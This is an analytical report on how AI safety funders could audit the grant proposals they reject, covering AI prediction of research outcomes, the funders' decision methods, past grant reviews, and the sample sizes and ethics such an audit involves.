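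*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to AI safety research. Models and experts read descriptions of two ideas for solving the same problem, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and predicted which had worked better. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. This comparison used only 45 pairs, so the gap is seven pairs and could partly be chance. The trained model's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that it had learned something, though no experts attempted that set. Models without the extra training did no better than guessing.

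Newer models seem to predict results with less help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how a proposed change would affect a machine-learning program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. But half of the changes were meant to make the program worse, and those may be easier to spot than a weak proposal among many that are all meant to succeed. The study did not compare the models with people. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that giving a model records of past experiments could improve its rankings more than switching to a different model did. A funder with good records of its own projects may therefore get better predictions from a model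 than a funder without them.

Evidence on rating whole proposals is weaker. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. In 57 to 61% of pairs of proposals, it would have picked the one reviewers preferred. Confidentiality rules limited the study to fairly small models that could run offline, and the models saw only two sections of each application, so the best current models might do better. They would still be predicting reviewers' opinions, which may be wrong.

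### Rereading every rejection

A model's main advantage in an audit is that it can read every rejected proposal. It could score thousands of them against the same criteria, and people could then reread those where its scores differed most from the original panel's judgments.

Even a weak model could help with that search. Suppose its scores have a 0.26 correlation with the true merit of rejected proposals, the same as the correlation between Gemma's scores and reviewers' average scores. If people reread the 20 proposals out of 100 that the model scored highest, they would see three or four of the ten best, compared with two in a random 20. The auditor would still need a random sample to learn how common misses are.

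A model's training data may include the results of old projects, just as a human rereader may already know how they turned out. To avoid this, Vivalt used only experiments whose results came out after each model's training data ended, switched off web search, and looked closely at papers where the predictions were almost exact. The models recognized none of the results in the final sample, although they recognized some in papers Vivalt had excluded because of earlier publicity. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 ideas whose results had never appeared online, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

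For old rejections, the auditor could use a model whose training ended before the funder decided, but such models are weaker. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, whose data ended in 2021, the same extra training as GPT-4.1, it reached only 53.7%. It is probably better to score new rejections immediately with a current model, store the scores, and check them against what happened years later.

A model can also learn to copy the preferences of past panels. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where earlier research had been published, then asked them to place new management ideas in one of four tiers of journal. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had accepted the paper. The best model was correct 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of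 journal editors and board members, and 31.1% for leading models without the training. Training one of the smaller models cost about $10 per field. A funder could cheaply train a model on its own decisions in this way, but the model would judge proposals much like the funder's panel does, so agreement between them would be almost no evidence that the panel was right. Training on the results of projects, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids copying the panel's preferences directly, but a funder has those results only for projects it funded.

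AI reviewers may also reward polished writing, a greater risk now that applicants can use AI to write their proposals. Some studies have found that models rate their own text more highly, although part of that preference disappears once researchers account for quality. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas, but they asked for a measurable prediction. Style has more room to influence a general rating of a proposal. An auditor could check for this by rewording some proposals without changing their plans and seeing whether the scores change.

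### Automated rejection in a British funding call

Funders have begun using AI in real funding decisions, partly because they have too many applications. UKRI plans to cut its processing times sharply by 2031. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes rising competition, which people attribute partly to AI-assisted applications and partly to tighter budgets. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses models to flag proposals that are unlikely to succeed, but people check the flagged proposals before the foundation rejects them.

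According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), CRANE, a UKRI-funded network for cybersecurity research, used AI to reject half of the applications to a call before any human had read them. The call was probably the one in CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026), which offered about £580,000 in grants of up to £50,000. Thelwall and colleagues give this approach some support, suggesting that AI alone might occasionally be acceptable for deciding on grants so small that expert review would cost too much.

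A funder that uses AI to remove proposals before human review has neither results nor human opinions for those proposals. If the AI tool matched reviewers' average scores only as well as Gemma did, rejecting the half it scored lowest would remove about a third of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth. If its scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the reviewers' averages, it would still remove about one in ten of them.

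A funder could check such a tool by sending reviewers some of the proposals the tool rejected, mixed with some it passed. If the reviewers would have funded none of 50 randomly chosen rejections, the share they would fund among all the tool's rejections is probably below 6%. That may not be low enough. If the tool rejected 100 of 200 applications in a call with 20 grants, 6% of those rejections would be six proposals, almost a third as many as the funder could support.

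After the criticism, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, as Jones (2026) reported in *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*. If the new reviewers don't know which applications the AI rejected, and CRANE publishes how their scores compare with the AI's decisions, the comparison will cover every proposal in the call.

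## How AI safety funders decide, and what is known of their rejections

AI safety funders handle far fewer proposals than NIH, and most of what they publish about their decisions concerns the grants they made. Studying their rejections therefore depends on the records each funder kept. Some funders have a score for every applicant they considered, while others may have little more than the application and a rejection email.

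### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, on which grants to make. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. Manifund hosts public funding requests and gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion, which is called regranting. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, helps several donors choose projects and split the cost.

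The table gives rough estimates from August 2026 of what these funders spend on AI safety, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 226 | Staff, with approval from senior staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | unknown | Staff and the donors they advise |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | 89 | Outside evaluators and the donor |
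| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 0 | Evaluators and several donors |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 234 | Donors and individual regrantors |
| LTFF | about 3 a year | no separate estimate | unknown | Fund managers |

Several of these figures are close to guesses. Coefficient's 2025 total covers only the grants listed on its website. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double the amount it seems to have directed in the first half of the year, and LTFF has not reported its payouts for a long time. Some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through each other. The table also leaves out large new funders such as the OpenAI Foundation, which might give about $250 million in 2026.

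Firmer or newer figures exist for only a few of these funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts that year's recommendations at $34.3 million, and the fund plans to distribute $20 to 40 million in 2026. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the platform has decided its first round of grants, for which it had expected $15 to 25 million. By the estimates, Coefficient gave nearly four times as much in 2025 as the other five funders together, so its mistakes probably matter most even if the estimates are well off.

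### What each method records about a rejection

At Coefficient, a grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it, and writes a recommendation to senior staff if it seems worth funding. The grantmaker may also ask for a different budget, suggest a new hire, or make later payments depend on milestones. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), a review for the donor-advice group Giving What We Can, describes a similar process at Longview. Longview's staff narrow a long list of options to a few, then fill in a standard form that covers how the project is supposed to help, what experts think of it, and whether someone else would pay for it.

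This method can produce an extensive record of a proposal that fails at the last stage. But staff write the full case mainly for grants they want to make. If a grantmaker rejects a proposal after one reading, the funder may have no written explanation, and perhaps nobody else there has looked at the proposal.

LTFF assigns each application to one fund manager, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and LTFF funds the application if the average is above a threshold. The threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 by 2023, when money was short, so a proposal rejected that year with an average of 2.7 would have won a grant earlier. Of the funders in the table, LTFF has the record most like NIH's scores, but a single overall score doesn't show what the managers liked or disliked, and the average may come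 from very few people.

SFF uses what it calls the S-process. Evaluators, 12 of them in 2025, state how valuable they think successive dollars to each applicant would be. The donor does the same for money entrusted to each evaluator, and an algorithm works out who gets what. Suppose that one evaluator has $100,000 to allocate and gives three applicants these invented values per dollar:

| Applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 |
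|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

The money goes where each dollar is worth most, so A and B get $50,000 each and C gets nothing. If the evaluator had another $50,000, it would go to C. The record therefore shows that C was next in line and, unlike an ordinary ranking, how much more money would have been needed to reach C.

A blank or a zero in such a record can also mean that nobody looked closely at the application. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a Speculation Grant, an early award from someone with a budget for the purpose, although evaluators can add other applications. Lightcone Commons uses nearly the same method without that requirement, but lets its evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. It asks them to rank more projects than they expect to fund, which should preserve their opinions of many projects that narrowly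 miss funding.

Lightcone Commons also lets several funders see the same proposal. Its *Apply for funding* says that funders, evaluators and people with their own grant budgets can read applications by default. These readers can usually see each other's evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between panels that work separately.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, which favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, much like a golden ticket. In SFF's 2025 round, three groups of evaluators worked in parallel, and more than a third of the recommended grants drew money from only one group. In Wang's data on rejected conference papers, choosing papers with a lone supporter worked no better than a lottery. But SFF's evaluators have limited budgets and can talk to applicants and each other, so they may be drawing on knowledge that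 a conference reviewer's score doesn't reflect. SFF lists grant amounts only for funded applicants, and it doesn't list results. It lets evaluators share their own inputs if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

Regranting probably leaves the fewest records of rejection. A Manifund regrantor can pass over a project without telling anyone. Funding requests on Manifund's site are public, so an auditor can find the ones that failed to raise money, but can't tell which regrantors considered and rejected them.

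### Projects the funder went looking for

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. Its staff design calls for proposals, pitch ideas to possible founders, and encourage grantees to be more ambitious. In 2026 it paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for this work. Longview Philanthropy likewise describes its grantmakers as filling gaps and launching new projects.

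When a funder seeks out the projects it supports, there are no rejected proposals to compare those grants with. The equivalent of a wrongly rejected proposal is a founder nobody approached or an idea nobody pursued. A grantmaker who left Coefficient's AI governance team in 2026 recalls that promising ideas came up regularly that the team never had the staff to explore. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, 70 of them to projects it sought out, and rejects 200 applications. Even a perfect study of the 200 rejections would test only how the funder chose the other 30 grants.

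Staff who reshape proposals cause a similar difficulty. If a grantmaker helped an applicant double the size of a project and replace half the plan, the project's success is weak evidence of how the original proposal would have done. Rejected proposals remain as the applicants first wrote them, and some might have become good grants with the same help.

### Reviews of grants already made

The most systematic public review of LTFF's results is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Nuño Sempere searched online for the outcomes of 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them.

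| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six unknown grants all succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some may have succeeded, because Sempere followed up on a few grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The review leaves out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

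Sempere judged each grant against its own purpose, so his tallies depend on how much he thought the fund should have expected. He rated a YouTube channel about AI safety as more successful than expected because its views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He rated a grant for a community center in Moscow as being as successful as expected because the center had survived and become financially independent. These ratings don't compare the value of the two grants, which could differ greatly.

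The review covers none of the applicants LTFF rejected in those rounds, so the fund could be either the good chooser or the poor chooser in the example at the start. Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did better. A fund would need to know how the inexperienced applicants it rejected turned out before using this finding to justify demanding more experience.

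Giving What We Can had access to private records when it evaluated one of Longview's funds in 2023. Townsend thought Longview's process was sound and its grants looked cost-effective, and found no clear reason to prefer either that fund or LTFF over the other. Giving What We Can therefore recommended both and split the money in its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks equally between them.

Townsend saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then left it unfunded. That case shows that Longview sometimes rejects projects after a full investigation, but not whether it rejects the right ones. Townsend disclosed that the evaluation took only about ten researcher-days per organization and that Giving What We Can had itself started the fund in 2022. Townsend added that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

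In 2026, Manifund looked back on three years of regranting and described successes that had received about $740,000, roughly a seventh of the $5.2 million its regrantors had spent. One was a $7,200 grant that let the philosopher Rob Long study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. He later founded an organization that tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare. Another was a $190,000 grant for a set of questions that researchers now use to measure dangerous knowledge in AI models.

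Manifund's main evidence for its regranting program is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus later merged into an organization that received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date. On this view, a few successes can prove the program's value.

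If one grant did more good than the whole program cost, the program was worth having, however badly the other grants went. But the $7.6 million valuation is based on what Coefficient was willing to pay, which is another funder's judgment, not a measure of what the grant achieved. Early grants can also make later ones easier to win, as the Dutch Veni study found. Even if the valuation is right, it doesn't show that Manifund's regrantors choose better than other people would, since they may have passed over several projects as good as Timaeus.

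Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that some of its most important grantees looked unimpressive at first. Coefficient's best-known example is MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a side project by some students. The first group under the MATS name had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

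That is a good reason not to demand a polished proposal, but other student projects may have looked just as unimpressive in 2019, and we can't tell from MATS's success how many of those Coefficient declined. The alumni figure similarly lacks a comparison with the applicants MATS rejected. MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, so many of the people it trains might have entered the field anyway.

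### Proposals near the line

In November 2023, LTFF published ten fictionalized examples of proposals it had very narrowly rejected, each based on one to three real applications. They ranged from $7,000 for research on how AI models learn social norms to $130,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment. One applicant wanted $10,000 to get a US green card and take a government job in AI policy. The fund said it had turned these proposals down for lack of money, and that grants just above its funding threshold were similar.

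The Long-Term Future Fund later published nine more examples, this time mixing proposals it had narrowly accepted with ones it had narrowly rejected. It did not say which were which, so readers cannot check whether it funded, for example, a $25,000 book on international AI law or a $50,000 community-building project in Southeast Asia.

The lists support the view that LTFF could have spent more without a sudden drop in quality. They are weaker evidence because the fund published them to attract donations, which gave it a reason to choose attractive examples. It warned that the ten proposals in the 2023 list were among the most promising it had recently rejected. Each example disguises or combines real applications, so nobody outside the fund can find out what the applicants went on to do.

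Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program that used the same kind of software as SFF, received about 600 requests for a total of $150 million. One evaluator identified $15 to 20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and LTFF, and thought that more time would have turned up another $5 to 10 million. He expected the program to distribute only $5 to 10 million, which would leave at least a third of the good grants he had already found unfunded, and perhaps as much as three quarters, by dollar value. Like the Dutch council's "fundable but not funded" category, this estimate shows how tight the budget was, but it depends on the evaluator's judgment of what was good.

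### Proposals that other funders picked up

Donors looking for overlooked projects have to ask why nobody has funded them yet. One of LTFF's managers warned in 2023 that when a project is well known in the field but still unfunded, established funders have often already considered it and may have had good private reasons to reject it. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the projects left over are worse on average than the original pool.

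Suppose 30 of 100 projects are good, and an established funder supports 20 of those and 10 of the rest. Of the 70 projects it rejects, 10 are good. A new donor who picks one of the rejected projects at random has a 14% chance of choosing a good one, compared with 30% if the donor had picked from all 100.

The manager supported the warning with nine anonymized examples. In one, a scientist told the fund that an academic's supposedly new line of research was already common in that field. In others, the fund had paid the applicant before and received either no work or mediocre work, or had found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism or faked data. Another grantmaker had serious doubts about one project leader's competence. Other funders or private donors later supported many of these projects, in some cases because they assumed LTFF would have funded them.

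The manager presents most of these as correct rejections. Several of the reasons would be hard to see in a written proposal, so someone rereading the file years later may struggle to tell why the fund said no. The examples show what the fund believed about the projects, but not how they turned out. The manager describes only one case of checking what happened after another funder funded a rejected project, and in that case the worries had proved unfounded.

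The argument also assumes that the established funder chooses well. If it had picked its 30 projects at random in the example above, 30% of its rejections would still be good, and a new donor would have no reason to avoid them. Projects that one funder rejected and another supported could help test this, but someone would have to trace all of them, including the ones that went well.

LTFF and some of Coefficient's staff have sometimes discussed applicants with each other. This can stop a dishonest applicant from moving from one funder to the next, but it can also spread one funder's mistake to another. The LTFF manager acknowledged that funders who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same errors, and welcomed a wider range of funders partly for that reason.

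How much a funder should worry that others have rejected a proposal depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. A member of Manifund's team illustrated this with invented numbers. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all 100 gains 600 units overall. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all loses 1,000. He thought that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at the start. Another reader of the LTFF manager's warning replied that a bad grant can do far more harm than wasting the money, for example if it supports someone careless with dangerous information. Neither offered data on how such grants turn out.

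### Rejected for lack of time

The former Coefficient grantmaker regularly saw plausibly deserving proposals rejected outright or left in the queue for too long, mostly because there were too few staff to assess them. In March 2026, he roughly estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million on average.

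His account is direct evidence from inside the largest funder, but he gives no count, and "plausibly" leaves open the possibility that many of the proposals would have failed a proper investigation. He was also trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. Still, the problem isn't unique to Coefficient. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that this more general grant program funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it could not examine them closely enough.

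A rejection for lack of time provides almost no evidence about a funder's ability to judge proposals, because staff did not finish evaluating the proposal. It may still be a serious mistake. If staff set proposals aside before learning much about them, those proposals should be closer in quality to the average application than the ones that failed a full investigation, so missed successes may be more common among them. The remedy would be more staff or a quicker first review rather than better judgment from existing staff.

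### Whether funders need scoring rubrics

The strongest public criticism of how these funders decide came in June 2025 from the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group that had run out of money. He argued that the major funders choose by informal impression instead of scoring proposals with a written rubric. He also thought they favor research over political advocacy. By his count, US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the funders' teams had four people with an academic outlook for every one with a background in advocacy.

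He had previously helped local governments distribute money for homelessness services. There, a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored what could not be counted, and everyone could see the results. He wanted AI safety funders to be able to overrule such scores, provided they wrote down why.

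CAIP's rejection letters support the complaint that applicants learn little. LTFF sent a standard form. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that its donors could not fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave more detail, saying that it doubted CAIP's political skills and that the group did not meet its especially high bar for lobbying organizations, which receive less favorable tax treatment and so have fewer potential donors. None of the letters contained a score, though funders may have records they do not share.

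Funders have given several reasons for not scoring proposals against a fixed rubric. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgment and awareness of risks, but it weighed them together without assigning points to each. One LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately includes people with different principles, so a single rubric would defeat the purpose. A second LTFF manager had hoped to compare projects by how much each dollar reduced the risk of catastrophe, but concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would game explicit targets. For example, if a rubric rewarded meetings with members of Congress, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones.

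Funders also have good reasons not to explain rejections in public. An explanation may expose private information, embarrass the applicant, or lead other funders to copy an uncertain judgment. Funders could still record their reasons without publishing them.

Evidence from other fields gives rubrics only modest support. NIH reviewers have detailed criteria and still disagree a great deal, so a rubric would not by itself make a funder's judgments reliable. But scoring each criterion separately would let a funder check which of its judgments predict outcomes, as was possible with the NeurIPS review forms.

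The charge of bias toward research is harder to assess. If 300 researchers and 100 advocates apply and a funder accepts 10% of each, it will support three researchers for every advocate without preferring either. A fair test would compare how often the funder accepts research and advocacy proposals of similar merit, but the critic had no such data. Even equal acceptance rates would not rule out bias, because advocates may not apply to a funder known to prefer research.

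CAIP's case cannot show whether the funders were right to reject it. Several funders turned it down, but they may not have judged it independently. One SFF evaluator told CAIP, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." CAIP then stopped operating, so there are no later results to compare with the funders' doubts.

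## Whether AI safety funders could be audited this way

An audit would need a random sample of dozens of rejected proposals, rather than a single case like CAIP's, and some way to judge what became of each one.

### Who holds the records

An audit without the funder's permission could start with grantmaking.ai, a platform housed at Manifund that gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026. According to its launch post, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applications would be mostly public and winners would have to publish brief updates every quarter. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the round drew 581 applications and funded 33. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the platform screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among the endorsed proposals, another 58 were endorsed but not funded, and an auditor could use those as the near misses.

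Reviewers could see each other's scores, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence, as on Lightcone Commons. The organizers considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Rejected applicants also don't have to report on their work, so an auditor who relied on the site would learn mostly about the funded applicants.

To learn whether rejected applicants found money elsewhere, an auditor could look them up in Trace, a public database of grants that Manifund compiles. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 1,800 recipients, and anyone can download it. But some funders don't publish their grants, so Manifund estimates their totals. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, of which Trace itemizes only 9%. Even Coefficient's public grant list, one of Trace's sources,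 omitted its $160 million grant to the organization that Timaeus joined.

A rejected applicant who is missing from Trace may therefore still have found funding. Suppose 30 of 100 rejected applicants did, and Trace lists 60% of such grants. The auditor would find 18 of them and might wrongly conclude that the other 12 had received no funding, so it is safer to ask the applicants.

The better records, such as SFF's evaluators' valuations, are private. Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past SFF rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, so the valuations cover almost no applicants whom SFF turned away completely. To study those applicants, an auditor would need the records of the roughly 40 people who award Speculation Grants.

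LTFF's scores may be the most useful, because the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 and many of the applicants it rejected have since had time to show results. EA Funds closed LTFF in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). Several of LTFF's former managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere, so a study of their past decisions would still be useful if someone preserves the files. Lightcone Commons took over LTFF's open applications and also imports proposals from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so it may soon hold several funders' verdicts on the same proposal.

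An auditor can't learn from a score alone why a proposal failed. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten turned down good ideas because of conflicts of interest, a poor match with its philosophy, or a lack of money or time. In SFF's 2026 round, some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward, and SFF later withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. An auditor would be wrong to count such cases as failures to recognize good work. Funders could prevent this mistake by picking a reason from a short list each time they reject a proposal.

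### What counts as a good result

These funders care most about whether AI causes a catastrophe, but an audit can't use that outcome because nobody could trace it to a $50,000 grant. CAIP's director contrasted AI governance with malaria, where a funder can track infection rates and learn which grants worked. He argued that funders in AI governance get very little feedback of this kind.

Citations are a poor substitute because they don't capture a safety test that an AI company runs before releasing a model, a clause that ends up in a law, or an engineer who changes careers. Other public evidence misses much of this too. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker who described the shortage of staff, says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. A funder may hear about such successes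 from its grantees but rarely from people it rejected. An auditor should therefore put the same questions to both groups, accept confidential evidence from both, and ignore anything the funder already knows about its own grantees.

FutureSearch's forecasts suggest a more suitable measure. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the company argues that a donor should care less about whether a project delivers what it promised than about whether influential people take up the work. Combined with a few simpler checks, this gives a short list that an auditor could apply to most projects:

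| Measure | When to check | What counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project went ahead | 12 months | Work on broadly the same plan, with a note of who paid | Whether the work was any good |
| It produced something | 12 months | The paper, tool, course or policy draft in the proposal | Ambitious plans that half succeeded |
| Outsiders used it | 24 months | An AI company, public body or unaffiliated research group relied on it | Uses that nobody will disclose |
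| People stayed in the field | 24 months | Applicants or trainees working mainly on AI safety | Whether they would have done so anyway |
| It did harm | 12 and 24 months | Two experts independently see a serious cost | Harm that appears later |

Seven years, the time the NeurIPS organizers waited before counting citations, would be too long. A method for testing one generation of AI models can be valuable for a year and obsolete soon after, and the funder may have closed or changed its whole approach by the time the results arrive. A two-year limit penalizes slow theoretical work, but an auditor could keep the list of sampled projects and check them again after five years without delaying the first report.

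The row on harm is needed because a rejected project can succeed and still have been a bad grant. Suppose a fund rejects a tool for studying how models learn because it fears the tool would mainly help companies train stronger models. Two years later, three companies use it. Measured by outside use, the rejection looks like a serious mistake, but that use may be exactly what the fund feared. A project can also succeed while weakening better work, for example by hiring four researchers who would otherwise have joined a stronger team.

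Funders could abuse this argument, because almost any successful AI project might have sped up progress in some way. The auditor should accept it only where the funder recorded the worry when it rejected the proposal. The auditor should then ask experts who don't know about the rejection whether the harm occurred. Crowding out is harder to check. The auditor could ask new staff what they would have done otherwise, though they may not know.

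### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a funder's weakest grants succeed more often than the proposals just below them, and the true rates are 30% and 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases in each group must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here that is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 per group and 580 in total. The grantmaking.ai round had almost exactly 580 applications, but only 33 winners. If a fifth of its rejected applicants succeed, the winners' success rate would have to be about 45% for an auditor to have the same chance of detecting a difference.

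The formula assumes that chance decided who got the money. A comparison at the cutoff needs many more cases because the score decides who gets a grant, so a statistical model has to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of being a better applicant. If ρ is the correlation between the score and getting a grant, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), which statisticians call the design effect. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) puts this factor at 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve and half of the applicants are above the cutoff, and reports that three to four is typical in education research.

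In practice, a cutoff design can need a far larger sample than an experiment. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four earlier studies and found that it needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students. The main reason is that researchers look only at a band around the cutoff. The usual rule for choosing the band would discard about half of the observations in a typical case, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog.

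| Way of comparing 30% with 20% | Total cases needed |
|---|---|
| Lottery with equal groups | 580 |
| Cutoff, using every applicant, half of them funded | about 1,600 |
| Cutoff, using a band around the line | about 5,200 to 9,900 |

The factor falls to 1.52 when only a tenth of applicants are above the line, but with groups this unequal even a lottery would need about 1,800 applicants, so the cutoff design would need about 2,700. These factors come from schools and may not carry over exactly to grants, but no plausible adjustment would make the required sample small enough for a fund that makes 100 grants a year.

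Estimating how many rejected projects turned out well takes far fewer cases. Suppose a fund rejects 800 proposals, and an auditor follows up a random 80 and finds that four became good projects. The estimate is 5%, or 40 proposals, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 12.3%, or about 11 to 98 proposals. This range is wide but can still be useful. If the fund's weakest grants succeed 30% of the time, rejected applicants have clearly done worse on average without the fund's money than the weakest grantees did with it. If the managers believed they had missed nothing, they would be wrong even at the low end of the range. Following up 320 proposals and finding 16 good ones would narrow the range to about 3% to 8%, but it would take four times the work.

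Either way, the figure describes what the applicants actually did, so 5% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the project counterfactual.

Following up a sample of rejected proposals, like funding a sample of them, will usually miss a rare, very large success. If one of the 800 rejected proposals led to something worth more than all the fund's grants combined, a sample of 80 would have a 90% chance of leaving it out. In the other 10% of cases, the auditor would find it, multiply by ten to estimate the total for all 800, and report ten such successes instead of one. To be 95% sure of including it, the auditor would have to follow up 760 of the 800.

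Venture capital has the same difficulty, since its investors also depend on a few big winners. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts the market-wide success rate at 1.9% and reports that leading firms succeed 2.9 times as often. By the formula above, reliably detecting even that large an advantage would take about 430 investments by leading firms and as many by others.

It makes more sense to search for the largest successes separately. A very successful organization is easy to notice, so an auditor could spend five minutes looking up each of the 800 applicants, about 67 hours in all, and list the few whose work is now well known in the field. The random sample would still be needed to find ordinary successes. Neither method would find a brilliant project that was abandoned because nobody funded it.

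### What it asks of applicants

People who apply for a grant agree to let a funder judge their proposal, but not to let strangers look into their careers two years later. The simplest remedy is to tell applicants about the audit on the application form and let them refuse. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a funder that told applicants it was testing an AI shortlisting tool on proposals and let them refuse.

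Refusals make the audit's result less precise. If eight of the 80 sampled applicants refuse and four of the remaining 72 did well, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Applicants who never reply add the same uncertainty, and there are likely to be many of them. When Astral Codex Ten published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, many grantees had not yet answered the request for news, partly because it had landed in their spam folders. Rejected applicants, who received no money, have less reason to reply. Paying them $50 to fill in a ten-minute form would help, as would promising that their answers won't affect later applications.

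For applications that people have already sent, the funder could ask the sampled applicants for permission. It could also have its own staff replace names with codes before handing over the files, as the Austrian Science Fund did. Codes give weak protection in a field this small, where many readers could probably identify "a former physicist in Prague who wanted $40,000 to study deception in language models". The auditor should publish totals and leave out any category with fewer than about five people. Examples should only illustrate these totals, and the auditor should change their details, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did in *The Grant Decision Boundary*.

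Auditors should also use public applications with restraint. If someone published a verdict on each person grantmaking.ai turned down, applicants would learn that an open application can be held against them years later, and the next round would probably draw fewer or more cautious applications.

### Whether grantmakers would play safe

A grantmaker who expects an audit may start choosing projects that are sure to produce something. Suppose one grantmaker makes ten grants that each have a 50% chance of achieving two units of good, and another makes ten that each have a 5% chance of achieving 40 units. The cautious grantmaker can expect 10 units and the bold one 20. But the bold grantmaker has a 60% chance of no successes, and an audit that counted successes would nearly always rank the cautious one higher.

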